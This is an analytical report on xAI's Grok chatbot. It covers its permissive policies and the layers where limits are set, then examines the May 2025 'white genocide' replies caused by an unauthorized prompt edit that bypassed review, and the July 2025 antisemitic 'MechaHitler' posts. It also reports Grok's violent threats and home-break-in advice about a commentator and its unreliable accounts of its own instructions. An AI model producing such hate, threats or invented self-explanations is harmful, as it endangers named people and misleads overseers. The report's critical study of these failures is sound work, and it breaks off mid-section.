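# xAI's permissive policies for Grok and the incidents that followed

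## What xAI promised and how a chatbot's limits are set

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an American company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word and writes answers this way. xAI launched Grok in November 2023, connected it to Musk's social network X, and advertised it as answering questions that other systems refuse. In 2025 Grok posted extremist and antisemitic text on X, and in the winter of 2025–26 it produced sexualized images of real people on a large scale. These incidents raise the question of whether Grok's lack of restraint caused the harm.

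People who make a slippery-slope argument oppose allowing one thing because they think it would make a worse thing more likely. In Grok's case, the first thing would be rude jokes and "spicy" answers, and the worse things would be the antisemitic posts and the images.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in an all-stock deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026). xAI became SpaceXAI in July, as Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reports. In October, Musk renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence after President Trump began pressing for "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*. This report uses "xAI" throughout because the main incidents happened under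 the original name or within days of the sale.

### The promise

xAI described what it was offering most fully in *Announcing Grok* (2023), dated 3 November. The company had modelled its chatbot on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the fictional guidebook in Douglas Adams's comic science fiction, and intended it to answer almost anything. xAI said Grok had "a rebellious streak" and would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", and it warned people who hate humour to stay away. Fortune (2023) opened its report on the launch with that warning.

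In its announcement, xAI promised that Grok would refuse fewer questions than its rivals. It wrote that AI tools should be useful to people of all backgrounds and political views, and did not promise a chatbot with particular politics. It wanted to empower users "subject to the law", and it undertook to develop reliable safeguards against catastrophic misuse. xAI also called Grok a very early beta after two months of training, conceded that it could produce false or contradictory information, and listed among its research problems how easily attackers can push AI systems into serious mistakes. xAI thus publicly acknowledged that the controls on such systems were weak on the same day it advertised a less restricted chatbot.

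Musk's own advertising went further in tone, though not obviously in substance. On 4 November he posted a screenshot of Grok answering a request for instructions on making cocaine. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's AI startup xAI unveils Grok* (2023) describes the reply, which was a refusal told as a joke: four steps, including getting a chemistry degree and setting up a secret laboratory somewhere remote, followed by "just kidding" and a warning that making the drug is illegal and dangerous. Musk added that Grok would tell a user who pushed no more than a reasonable web search would turn up. Of everything he or the company said at launch, this came closest to a rule on dangerous information.

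Musk complained about chatbots' politics as well as their refusals. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training its chatbot to be politically correct, and that he would build a "TruthGPT" instead. In July he called a politically correct AI "incredibly dangerous". Later, in an exchange with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, he equated training an AI to be "woke", a hostile term for progressive views on race, gender and similar subjects, with training it to lie. Musk treated the two complaints as one, but a chatbot can lean left or right however much it refuses. A developer can reduce refusals by removing limits, but to correct a political lean it has to change what the chatbot says.

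Early Grok had an optional "fun mode" for its comic persona, which the chatbot described as edgy and a reviewer at *Vice* found "incredibly cringey". xAI removed it in December 2024, but within weeks described a replacement on its website. TechCrunch's *Grok may soon get an 'Unhinged Mode'* (2025) quotes the page, where xAI said that replies in the new mode were "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", like those of an amateur stand-up comic. TechCrunch could not yet find the mode in use, and suggested that Musk might be trying to deliver on the original vision for Grok. By the end of February 2025, paying users of Grok's voice feature could choose an "unhinged" personality. Musk had already made the same pitch for images. *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X's chatbot* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he called Grok the "most fun AI in the world" when it began generating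 them.

### What the early model was like

Grok did not match its marketing. Paying subscribers of X got access in early December 2023, and on 8 December David Rozado, a research scientist who studies political bias in language models, posted Grok's results on the Political Compass Test. This online quiz scores people from left to right on economic policy and from authoritarian to libertarian on social policy. Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023) reported that Grok, like ChatGPT, came out left-leaning and libertarian. Grok landed somewhat further left than ChatGPT.

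Musk replied that the chart exaggerated the situation and that the test did not seem accurate to him, but he promised immediate action to move Grok "closer to politically neutral", according to Business Insider. Elsewhere he blamed the training data, saying that the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot Grok is too woke for its audience*). Rozado stood by his findings. *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his conclusion that Grok's answers to political questions often tend to be left of centre. The post adds that the picture is complicated and that the tests have problems.

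Musk had a point about the Political Compass Test. Respondents must say how far they agree with each of 62 statements, and these forced choices may not match what a chatbot writes in an open conversation. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used the same quiz and called such tests an imperfect proxy. But it is harder to attribute the result to a flawed test when many tests agree. Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* later gave eleven political tests to 24 models, including Grok, and most of the tests classed most of the models as left of centre. University of Notre Dame's *How Chatbots became Political* found that even Grok's fun mode, which xAI had built to be edgy, was more liberal than the median model. It was classed as a "Democratic Mainstay", the Pew Research Center's name for a group of moderate and loyal Democratic voters.

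Later versions of Grok scored differently. Rozado's *New results of state-of-the-art LLMs* averaged four tests and found Grok-3, released in February 2025, closer to the political centre than its competitors. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* similarly found that the next model, Grok 4, was to the right of most rivals but still left of centre, and that it tended to take extreme positions and to disagree where other systems agreed. Promptfoo sells tools for testing language models and designed this test itself, so its figures deserve some caution. The tests also differ too much to be read as one series. Still, none of them supports the idea that Grok was right-wing from the start, or that a looser refusal policy made it so.

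### Where a limit sits

Developers can set or loosen a chatbot's limits in at least five places: training, the system prompt, the text the chatbot retrieves, filters, and the design of the product around it. The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case where a city councillor posts on X that crime in her district has doubled. A user who dislikes the councillor tags Grok in a reply and writes, "Is she lying? Don't hold back."

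Training came months earlier. The developer first trains a model to predict text from a huge collection of documents, producing a base model. It then fine-tunes that model, training it further on examples of the answers it wants and often on human ratings of the model's attempts. By the time the user writes, this training has done much to settle how readily the model will accuse a named person of lying, how it interprets "don't hold back", and which way it tends to lean on crime. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*, the study of 24 models found that the leftward lean appeared after fine-tuning and was absent from the base models, and that a developer could shift it at low cost. This counts against Musk's explanation, because if the internet's slant were the whole cause, the base models should show the lean too. The evidence is weak, though,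 because base models often answer test questions incoherently, which could hide a lean.

The next layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives a chatbot before it reads the user's message. This layer is the quickest to change because an edited line takes effect in every conversation at once, with no retraining. In the councillor's case, the operator might have written "be blunt", which loosens a limit, or "treat police statistics as unreliable", which pushes the answer in one direction. The model processes either line as text along with the rest of its input, not as a command in ordinary software, and the line can affect requests that its author never had in mind.

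FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarizes a New York Times analysis that shows how imprecise such adjustments can be. The newspaper asked successive versions of Grok the questions from an ideology survey. Musk had said that he was working on making Grok less "woke". By 11 July 2025, in the same week as the antisemitic posts, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, above all on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

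Grok may also search before it answers. xAI's announcement presents live access to X as a unique and fundamental advantage, and in this example Grok might fetch the councillor's post, the replies below it, and other posts about crime in the city. These are added to the same text as the system prompt and the question. If the thread is full of abuse, Grok's answer may become abusive too, because language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. Grok can pick up falsehoods in the same way. In April 2024, when many verified users of X were spreading a false story that Iran had attacked Israel, Grok treated it as real and produced a headline and a paragraph of summary. A few days later it treated jokes about a solar eclipse as fact and wrote "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled". Nobody had loosened a limit to cause these mistakes, and a polite, cautious chatbot with the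 same feed could have made them too.

Filters are separate programs that check the user's message before the model sees it, or the answer before the user does. An input filter would probably let the question about the councillor through, since it contains nothing forbidden. An output filter might catch a slur or a threat in the reply. Filters still work when the system prompt has made the model more reckless, so a developer can permit a great deal of rudeness and still block the worst replies. But filters are crude. Users get past them by rephrasing, and a filter strict enough to stop those users will also block a historian who quotes a slur to explain it. Refusing harmless or legitimate requests in this way is called over-refusal, and avoiding it was a large part of what xAI promised.

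The last layer is the product, which determines who can use Grok and who sees its answers. In a private chat, only the user would read Grok's verdict on the councillor, and he would have asked for any foul language in it. On X, Grok could post the same words publicly, under its own name, beneath the post of the councillor, who hadn't asked for them. She, her neighbours and anyone else who opened the thread could read them, and other users could copy the request within minutes. Grok was at first available only to paying subscribers. It opened to free users, with limits on use, in December 2024, so its later mistakes had a much larger audience.

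A chatbot's limits are set in separate layers, so "unrestrained" is a poor description of any real system. A developer can loosen the system prompt while tightening the filters, or leave the model unchanged and move it from private chats to a public platform.

### Three permissions that xAI sold together

xAI's looser policy also covered three different things: permission to offend, permission to take contested political positions, and permission to produce sexual content.

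Permission to offend is mostly about tone. Any harm depends on whether the target agreed to it, and a user who switches on an insulting voice has agreed. Political permission is about substance, because it lets the chatbot give a view where comparable systems decline or hedge. Telling the chatbot which view to give is different, although users can't tell the two apart from its answers. Sexual content is a separate issue. An erotic story about invented adults injures nobody in particular, but a sexual image of a real woman made without her consent injures her, whatever the chatbot's tone or politics.

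xAI nonetheless tended to bundle these permissions. The "unhinged" voice personality of February 2025 could scream, swear, insult the user and role-play sexual scenes, according to AIN's *xAI releses an 'unhinged' voice mode for Grok 3* (2025), so the setting that gave a customer coarse jokes also permitted sexual content. SpaceX grouped the permissions the same way in 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to disclose risks to investors. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes a single passage of the filing that covers both the unhinged voice and Spicy mode, the setting of xAI's image and video tool Grok Imagine that allows nudity and sexual content. SpaceX described such modes as "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs". Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now* adds that the company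 named regulatory and reputational dangers. The passage shows that the modes were permissive by design, but it is not an admission that either had caused a particular harm, since firms list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Anyone who blames an incident on permissiveness has to say which permission caused it. For example, permission to tell dirty jokes is unlikely to explain a false claim about an election, and permission to discuss immigration frankly does not explain a nude image.

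### Four ways an output can go wrong

A permissive policy is a developer's decision to let its system produce content that comparable systems refuse. Harm can result from such a policy, happen alongside it, or have nothing to do with it. Four terms distinguish these cases, and their examples are invented.

*Permitted output* is output that the developer's policy allowed at the time. For example, a user might turn on a rude setting, paste in a friend's wedding poem and ask for a savage review. If the chatbot writes one and the friend is hurt, the chatbot has still worked as the developer intended, so anyone who objects is objecting to the policy itself.

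In *spillover*, an instruction or feature meant to loosen a chatbot's limits causes it to produce output that the policy forbids. Suppose an operator bans ethnic slurs but also tells its chatbot not to shy away from offensive humour. A teacher then asks for a short description of a religious festival, and the second sentence of the reply contains a slur that would not have appeared without the instruction about humour.

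*Steering* means instructing a chatbot to favour a particular claim, rather than merely allowing it to make that claim. For example, an operator who has invested in a dam could write in the system prompt that the dam has been a success, and a user who asks about river fish might then get three paragraphs praising the dam. This instruction does not loosen any of the chatbot's limits, and even the most restrictive chatbot could be steered in the same way.

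The remaining cause, *control failure*, covers missing or inadequate review, testing, filtering or monitoring. For example, an engineer editing the system prompt on a Friday might accidentally delete the line that stops the chatbot giving out home addresses. If no colleague checks the change, no test runs, and nobody looks at the chatbot's public replies until Monday, it could give out addresses all weekend even though the company's policy on them is as strict as any other company's.

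Real incidents seldom fall under only one of these categories. For example, an operator might tell its chatbot to be edgy and to treat official health advice as a lie, and release the change without testing it. The chatbot might then mock a nurse by name for recommending a vaccine, use an insult that the operator's rules prohibit, and continue like this for two days. The mockery would be permitted behavior, the prohibited insult would be spillover, treating health advice as a lie would be steering, and letting it continue for two days would be a control failure. It is more useful to ask what would have happened without each of these than to ask which one was "the" cause.

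Control failure needs particular care as an explanation, because almost any bad output can be blamed afterwards on a filter that somebody should have built. A company will often find that explanation more comfortable than one that blames its policy. But a missing filter mostly explains why an output reached the public, and much less about why the chatbot produced it. A permissive policy can also make control harder. A developer that asks for offensive jokes but bans hateful ones needs reviewers and filters that can tell them apart, which is harder than keeping a polite chatbot polite. Controls that would have been good enough for a stricter system may therefore fail under a permissive one.

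## The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

Three months before Grok began answering questions about baseball with remarks on South Africa, an xAI employee had already altered its political answers. In February 2025, users of the newly released Grok 3 asked it who spread the most misinformation, and then asked to see its reasoning. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

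Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his explanation that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

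Babuschkin thought the system had worked as it should, since xAI let users read its prompts. But The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump, gets briefly censored* (2025) points out that the system prompt also contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against Grok pasting the prompt into answers by accident.

The February instruction steered Grok by restricting it. It excluded a body of evidence from Grok's answers to one question, which favoured the company's owner.

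### Wednesday 14 May

On 12 May, the Trump administration brought a small group of white South Africans from the Afrikaner minority to the United States as refugees. Trump said they faced a genocide at home, which the South African government strongly denied. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had repeatedly accused its politicians of promoting "white genocide". Czopek found no evidence that the country had sponsored or organized killings of white farmers. South African courts and officials attribute attacks on farms to general crime that affects all races.

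Two days later Grok began raising the subject in public, in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* reports that when a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson, Grok supplied a figure and then moved on to farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers. A user who asked about a pitcher's pay got an answer that didn't mention baseball. Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* describes how Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, asked Grok "is this true?" about a photograph from a dog show, and Grok replied that the claim of white genocide was highly controversial. When users complained that it had gone off topic, Grok would apologize and then bring up South Africa again.

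Grok hedged in most of the quoted replies. It called the claim "debated", cited groups that believe it, and often added that South African courts or mainstream analysts do not. These replies could lead a reader to think that a fringe theory was an open question, which is a subtler kind of misinformation than flatly asserting that the genocide is real.

The replies stopped within a few hours of attracting attention, and many were deleted from X. Accounts differ on who deleted them. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says only that "someone" did. Much of the surviving record is therefore screenshots and press reports, and it is hard to say how many people received these replies.

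xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then posted a statement late on Thursday 15 May. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces it in full. At about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated the company's policies and values, and whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person, publish the wording or explain how the circumvention worked. If its time is right, the altered prompt went live before dawn, and X users noticed the problem before the company did.

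### How one instruction reached every conversation

Before xAI commented, two computer scientists told 404 Media that the system prompt was the most likely cause. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta based this on how irrelevant the replies were to users' questions. Retraining a model to hold a particular view is slow, and he would expect it to affect only questions about that view, whereas a system prompt is placed before every message and can affect any reply.

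Golbeck's message consisted of a picture of a dog and three words, and the system prompt included a passage about South Africa. A human employee given the same instruction would assume that it applied only when South Africa came up. A language model does not reliably limit an instruction to the cases where it is relevant, and a question as short as "is this true?" provides little other context, so the passage about South Africa could easily supply the missing subject. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), a researcher interviewed about the later antisemitic posts said more generally that these models do not precisely understand their system prompts.

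Golbeck noticed that Grok kept making nearly identical points, whereas a chatbot's answers usually vary. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and had mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. Her theory fits xAI's later statement, although an instruction in a prompt controls a chatbot's replies less strictly than code would. That may be why some users got their baseball statistics first and others got none.

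Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech considered two other mechanisms. xAI might have fine-tuned Grok so heavily on new examples that it applied what it learned everywhere. Or it might have amplified the parts of Grok's network that represent a particular concept, as Anthropic deliberately did in 2024 with the Golden Gate Bridge in its chatbot Claude. When asked how to spend ten dollars, that version of Claude recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Both methods take much more work than editing a prompt, and xAI's statement has since made them unlikely explanations for the May replies.

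Riedl also said that if the system prompt was the cause, xAI had released the change without enough testing. This is hard to dispute, because anyone who asked the altered chatbot a few ordinary questions would probably have seen the fault within minutes.

### Grok's explanations of itself

When users asked Grok why it was doing this, it often answered that it was following instructions. It told one user that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic, SpaceDaily reports. It gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the instruction. In the version quoted in *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, Grok was to treat "white genocide" as a fact and work this view into its answers "even if the query is unrelated".

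Grok's account of its prompt would explain the replies, but it calls for caution because a model asked to explain odd behaviour will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Tufekci herself reached this conclusion in a New York Times essay, writing that there may have been no such prompt, or a different one, and that Grok may have "fabricated a plausible story". *Grok Goes Bonkers Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025) quotes the essay at length.

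Grok's output is still some evidence of what its instructions were. A model processes its system prompt as text and can copy from it, and the line that users extracted in February turned out to be genuine. But users can't tell a copied instruction from an invented one. xAI's statement confirms that a political instruction existed, but not that it had the wording Grok gave. Grok's replies don't settle the matter either. They repeatedly mentioned that courts and mainstream analysts disagreed, which fits poorly with an instruction to treat the genocide as real. The supposed wording may have been false, or a real instruction may have conflicted with Grok's training and the rest of its prompt. Riedl told 404 Media that models can behave unpredictably in such conflicts.

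Grok's later explanations are even weaker. After xAI published its statement, Grok told a user that "some rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts, and it told a Rolling Stone writer that the culprit was probably not Musk, because he would have no need to sneak around. Grok had no way to identify who had edited the prompts, and by then it could have drawn on the company's statement and thousands of posts about it.

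### The number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust

On 15 May, after the South African replies had died down, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok answered about six million, attributing the figure to "mainstream sources", but wrote that it was sceptical of the figure without primary evidence because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide.

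Abundant primary evidence supports the figure. SAN's *Musk's Grok caps off a tumultuous May* (2025) cites the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which says that historians compiled it from surviving German records, prewar and postwar population studies, and documents left by Jews and resistance groups. Grok's condemnation doesn't excuse the reply, because the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes grossly minimizing the number of victims, as The Independent (2025) notes.

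*Grok's Fixation on South Africa* says that the company attributed this reply to the unauthorized change of 14 May. Other reports say that the explanation came from Grok itself. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) reports that when a user asked Grok on Friday why it had been sceptical, it answered that the change had made it question mainstream narratives. Futurism quotes another answer, in which Grok defended the original reply as "nuanced, not skeptical" and in line with historical debates. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted on 19 May that xAI had not said whether the two episodes were connected.

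Grok's replies about South Africa and the Holocaust may have been connected. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts of South Africa could have carried over to the Holocaust, probably unintentionally. But the South African replies had stopped the day before, which fits poorly with that explanation, and the prompt for Grok's X account, which xAI published that week, offers another. It told Grok, "You are extremely skeptical," and, according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, not to blindly defer to mainstream authority or media. Grok's reply about the Holocaust reads very much like an application of those lines.

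Who is to blame depends on which text caused the reply. If it was the rogue instruction, the reply was a side effect of steering. If it was the published lines, the reply was spillover from wording that xAI had approved to make Grok less deferential, and which had led Grok to cast doubt on one of the best-documented crimes in history. Nobody outside xAI can tell which it was without a record of the prompt in use when Grok wrote the reply. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

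French prosecutors later examined Holocaust denial by Grok, but in different posts, which it wrote in French in November 2025 about the gas chambers at Auschwitz.

### What xAI promised

xAI's statement of 15 May announced three remedies. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could read and comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that its automated systems missed.

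xAI kept the first promise at once, though incompletely. It created a public collection of prompts, and in early July reporters used it to spot a new line about politically incorrect claims the day before Grok's antisemitic posts. But when xAI explained those posts, it blamed other lines that had never appeared there. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, found the omission and concluded that updating the collection by hand was "clearly not adequate". He wanted xAI to publish each prompt automatically when it went into use.

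Even a complete collection of prompts would cover only one of the ways a developer can shape answers. In April, tests had shown that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suggested that the company might be adjusting the model by other means, such as fine-tuning. That is possible, but Grok also searches before it answers, so different search results could also explain the change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about these other controls too.

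xAI gave no dates for the other two remedies, the extra checks and the monitoring team, and there is no public confirmation that either was in place by July. Platformer welcomed the plans but said xAI would have to follow through, and noted that the company had just missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework. The July posts show that whatever xAI had built by then was insufficient. They don't prove that xAI broke its promises, since a reviewer can approve a bad prompt change and a monitoring team can be slow.

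### Permission, steering and company culture

The May replies are a poor example of what happens when a developer lets a chatbot say more, because by xAI's own description the instruction directed Grok to give a particular response. Such steering also works on cautious chatbots. When Claude recommended bridge tolls, its developer had made it fixated on the bridge but no more permissive. If xAI had only told Grok that it was free to discuss claims of white genocide, users who asked about South Africa might have received worse answers, but the baseball podcast would have received only its statistics.

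Failed internal controls also help explain the incident. One person bypassed the review process and changed what Grok told the public, apparently without facing a test or setting off an alarm. xAI had known since February that an employee could do this.

Even if all of this is true, Grok's permissive reputation may have mattered. A company that advertises its contempt for other developers' caution may attract people who regard review as a nuisance, or teach its employees to see it that way. The views of xAI's owner on South Africa were public, and an employee might have expected thanks for the edit. Babuschkin himself treated culture as a cause in February, although he blamed a new employee for not having fully absorbed xAI's culture. There is also some documentary evidence of political pressure. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* cites internal guidance, reviewed by Business Insider, that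 told data labelers to look out for "woke ideology". The same guidance told them to avoid racism and antisemitism, so xAI did set some rules.

The objection treats a permissive content policy and lax control over prompt changes as the same thing, but a company can dislike refusals and still require a second person to approve every prompt change. Deference to an owner's opinions is a separate issue, and could exist even at a company with a very strict chatbot. Other companies also make hasty changes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and Platformer describes constant tinkering with system prompts across the industry.

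An investigator would need xAI's internal records to show that culture made the May change easier, including who wrote the instruction, whether anyone asked for it, and how the person got around review. Records of how often employees skipped review for routine technical edits would also help. A habit of skipping it would point to general sloppiness, while skipping it only for political edits would suggest a different cause. Other useful evidence would include staff testimony about what happened to colleagues who objected to risky changes, and comparable records from a developer with stricter policies. xAI has published none of this, and the employee can't be interviewed because their name isn't public.

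## The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Less than two months after the replies about South Africa, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X. xAI gave a fuller explanation this time and published the instructions it blamed, so outsiders can compare its account with the timing and content of the posts.

### From Musk's complaint to the apology

The changes to Grok that summer followed an answer that Musk disliked. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. According to NPR, this has been true since at least 2001. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a version that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements for xAI to use in training. Czopek found many falsehoods among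 the replies, including claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths.

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, xAI added lines to the system prompts it had been publishing since May. The Verge quoted them in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. xAI instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated.

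The public could not see the next change. According to xAI, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July it updated code that runs before Grok's X account produces a reply, and the update accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt. xAI's staff noticed bad replies on Tuesday morning and disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 p.m., roughly 16 hours after the update.

On the same Tuesday, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims. Grok stopped giving text answers in public, and a while later it stopped generating images too. At about 7 p.m. Eastern time, its account announced that xAI was removing the inappropriate posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

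On Wednesday 9 July, Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. That day he also launched the next model, Grok 4, which xAI had planned before the scandal. On the night of 11 to 12 July, xAI apologized in a thread on Grok's account for "the horrific behavior that many experienced", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports.

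### What Grok wrote

The best-known posts followed flooding in Texas that killed children at a Christian summer camp. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called the dead "future fascists". Grok claimed that a woman in a screenshot of a video was the account's owner, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children, and commented on her surname with the words "every damn time", an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. NPR found what looked like the same video on TikTok from 2021, and the woman in it appeared to have no connection with the account. When users asked what the remark meant, Grok said the name was of Ashkenazi Jewish origin and added a series of stereotypes about Jews.

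Far-right users were delighted. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network known for extremist content, posted that "incredible things are happening". Below his post, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to "deal with this problem", and Grok named Hitler. When asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up, taking away their rights and sending them to camps, and recommended this approach because it was total.

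Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* quotes another post in which Grok said that if it could worship a deity, it would worship Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

In Poland, Grok abused politicians. In one post full of obscenities, it called Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor who had sold the country to Germany and the EU. The post drew more than 880,000 views before it disappeared, according to Notes from Poland. Law and Justice, the national-conservative opposition party, regularly accuses Tusk of serving Germany. But Grok also insulted Mateusz Morawiecki, a former prime minister from that party, so its abuse did not follow one party's line. It made its crudest remarks about Tusk's wife in reply to a user who had asked it to describe a crisis in the couple's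 marriage in the style of a gangster film.

Turkish authorities complained that Grok had insulted President Tayyip Erdogan, the country's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. A Turkish court then blocked access to some of Grok's content, as Wlodarczak-Semczuk (2025) reports in *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments*.

Other users asked Grok for violent fantasies about Will Stancil, a political commentator in Minnesota who posts often on X. Grok wrote graphic descriptions of his rape and murder, and it gave one user advice on breaking into his home. Stancil counted hundreds of such posts by the end of the day. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, he said Grok had previously refused such prompts. The threats came only weeks after a gunman had killed a Minnesota state lawmaker, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst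 Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) points out.

A plan for breaking into a man's home is not "politically incorrect" in any ordinary sense. An account of Grok's behaviour on 8 July therefore has to explain why it stopped refusing such requests as well as why it made antisemitic posts.

### How xAI explained it

xAI blamed instructions that it had retired but never deleted from its code. When the update of 7 July brought them back, they described Grok as "maximally based", slang for holding opinions without apology, often right-wing ones. They also described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Grok was to be "extremely skeptical", to mention any news event related to a post, to reflect the post's tone, context and language, and to reply "just like a human" while keeping things engaging.

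Instructions about tone are risky for a chatbot that answers in public threads, because the thread is part of the text that the model continues. In Torba's thread, the user's question presented Jews as a problem to be solved. A chatbot with neutral instructions might have rejected that premise. Grok's instructions to match the tone, engage the user and not worry about giving offence made agreement more likely. Its reply could then become part of the thread for the next question.

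xAI's account of the effects is similar. The company said that the instructions led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already triggered, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". They also led it to follow earlier posts when it should have refused "unsavory requests". This would cover the Stancil posts, for which antisemitic instructions would be a poor explanation.

xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the responsible lines. In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system and repeat a test to see whether the fault goes away. Here, that would mean removing one instruction and rerunning a thread that had produced an extremist reply. xAI identified three lines as the main causes: the line about not being afraid to offend, the line about reflecting the tone of the post, and the line about replying like a human and being engaging.

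Surprisingly, the list omits "maximally based", which seems at least as provocative as the line about offending people. It also omits "extremely skeptical", even though that was in the published prompt in May, when Grok doubted the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI may have tested both lines and found that they mattered little. But it did not publish how many threads it reran, how often each version failed, or whether it removed lines in combination. Instructions that are fairly harmless separately can be harmful together, so a list of individual lines may be incomplete.

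Grok also gave contradictory explanations. It called the name MechaHitler "pure satire", and later on Tuesday described its posts as an error "from an earlier model iteration", although xAI had not yet replaced the model. PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* reports that Grok told a Polish fact-checker that Musk's update on Friday had made it "more 'based' and right-wing". The word "based" also appears in the instructions xAI disclosed a few days later, so Grok may have copied it from its prompt, but this is weak evidence because the word is very common slang on X.

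### Was the model at fault?

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". Its main evidence was that no other service using Grok's models was affected, and this does suggest that the trigger was in the X account's software. But a trigger needn't be the whole cause, and the ablations cannot rule out a weakness in the model, because they vary the instructions while the model stays the same. A better test would give the same instructions and threads to other companies' models and compare the replies.

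Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”* quotes the programmer Ian Bicking's objection that other models "can't be pushed into racism, Nazism, and ideating rape" by a small change to a system prompt. Bicking argued that even if the change unlocked the behaviour, Grok's response pointed to a much looser approach to safety at xAI. He offered no test results, and "can't" is probably too strong, since people can manipulate most chatbots. But the prompt lines blamed for the posts do not mention Jews, Hitler or rape. A developer that trains its model firmly against hate and threats should expect that training to hold when the model is told to be engaging.

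xAI's description of its own testing also raises questions. The company said that before releasing changes to Grok on X, it tests the account's special prompt against the range of personas found among X users. That should include extremists and trolls. Either xAI did not run these tests on the update of 7 July, perhaps because it looked like a routine code change, or it ran them and they missed the problem. xAI has not said which.

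Afterwards, xAI deleted the retired instructions, simulated the threads that had gone wrong, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. In May, it had promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and extra checks. In July, hours passed between the first bad replies that staff noticed and the shutdown.

### The "politically incorrect" line and other suspects

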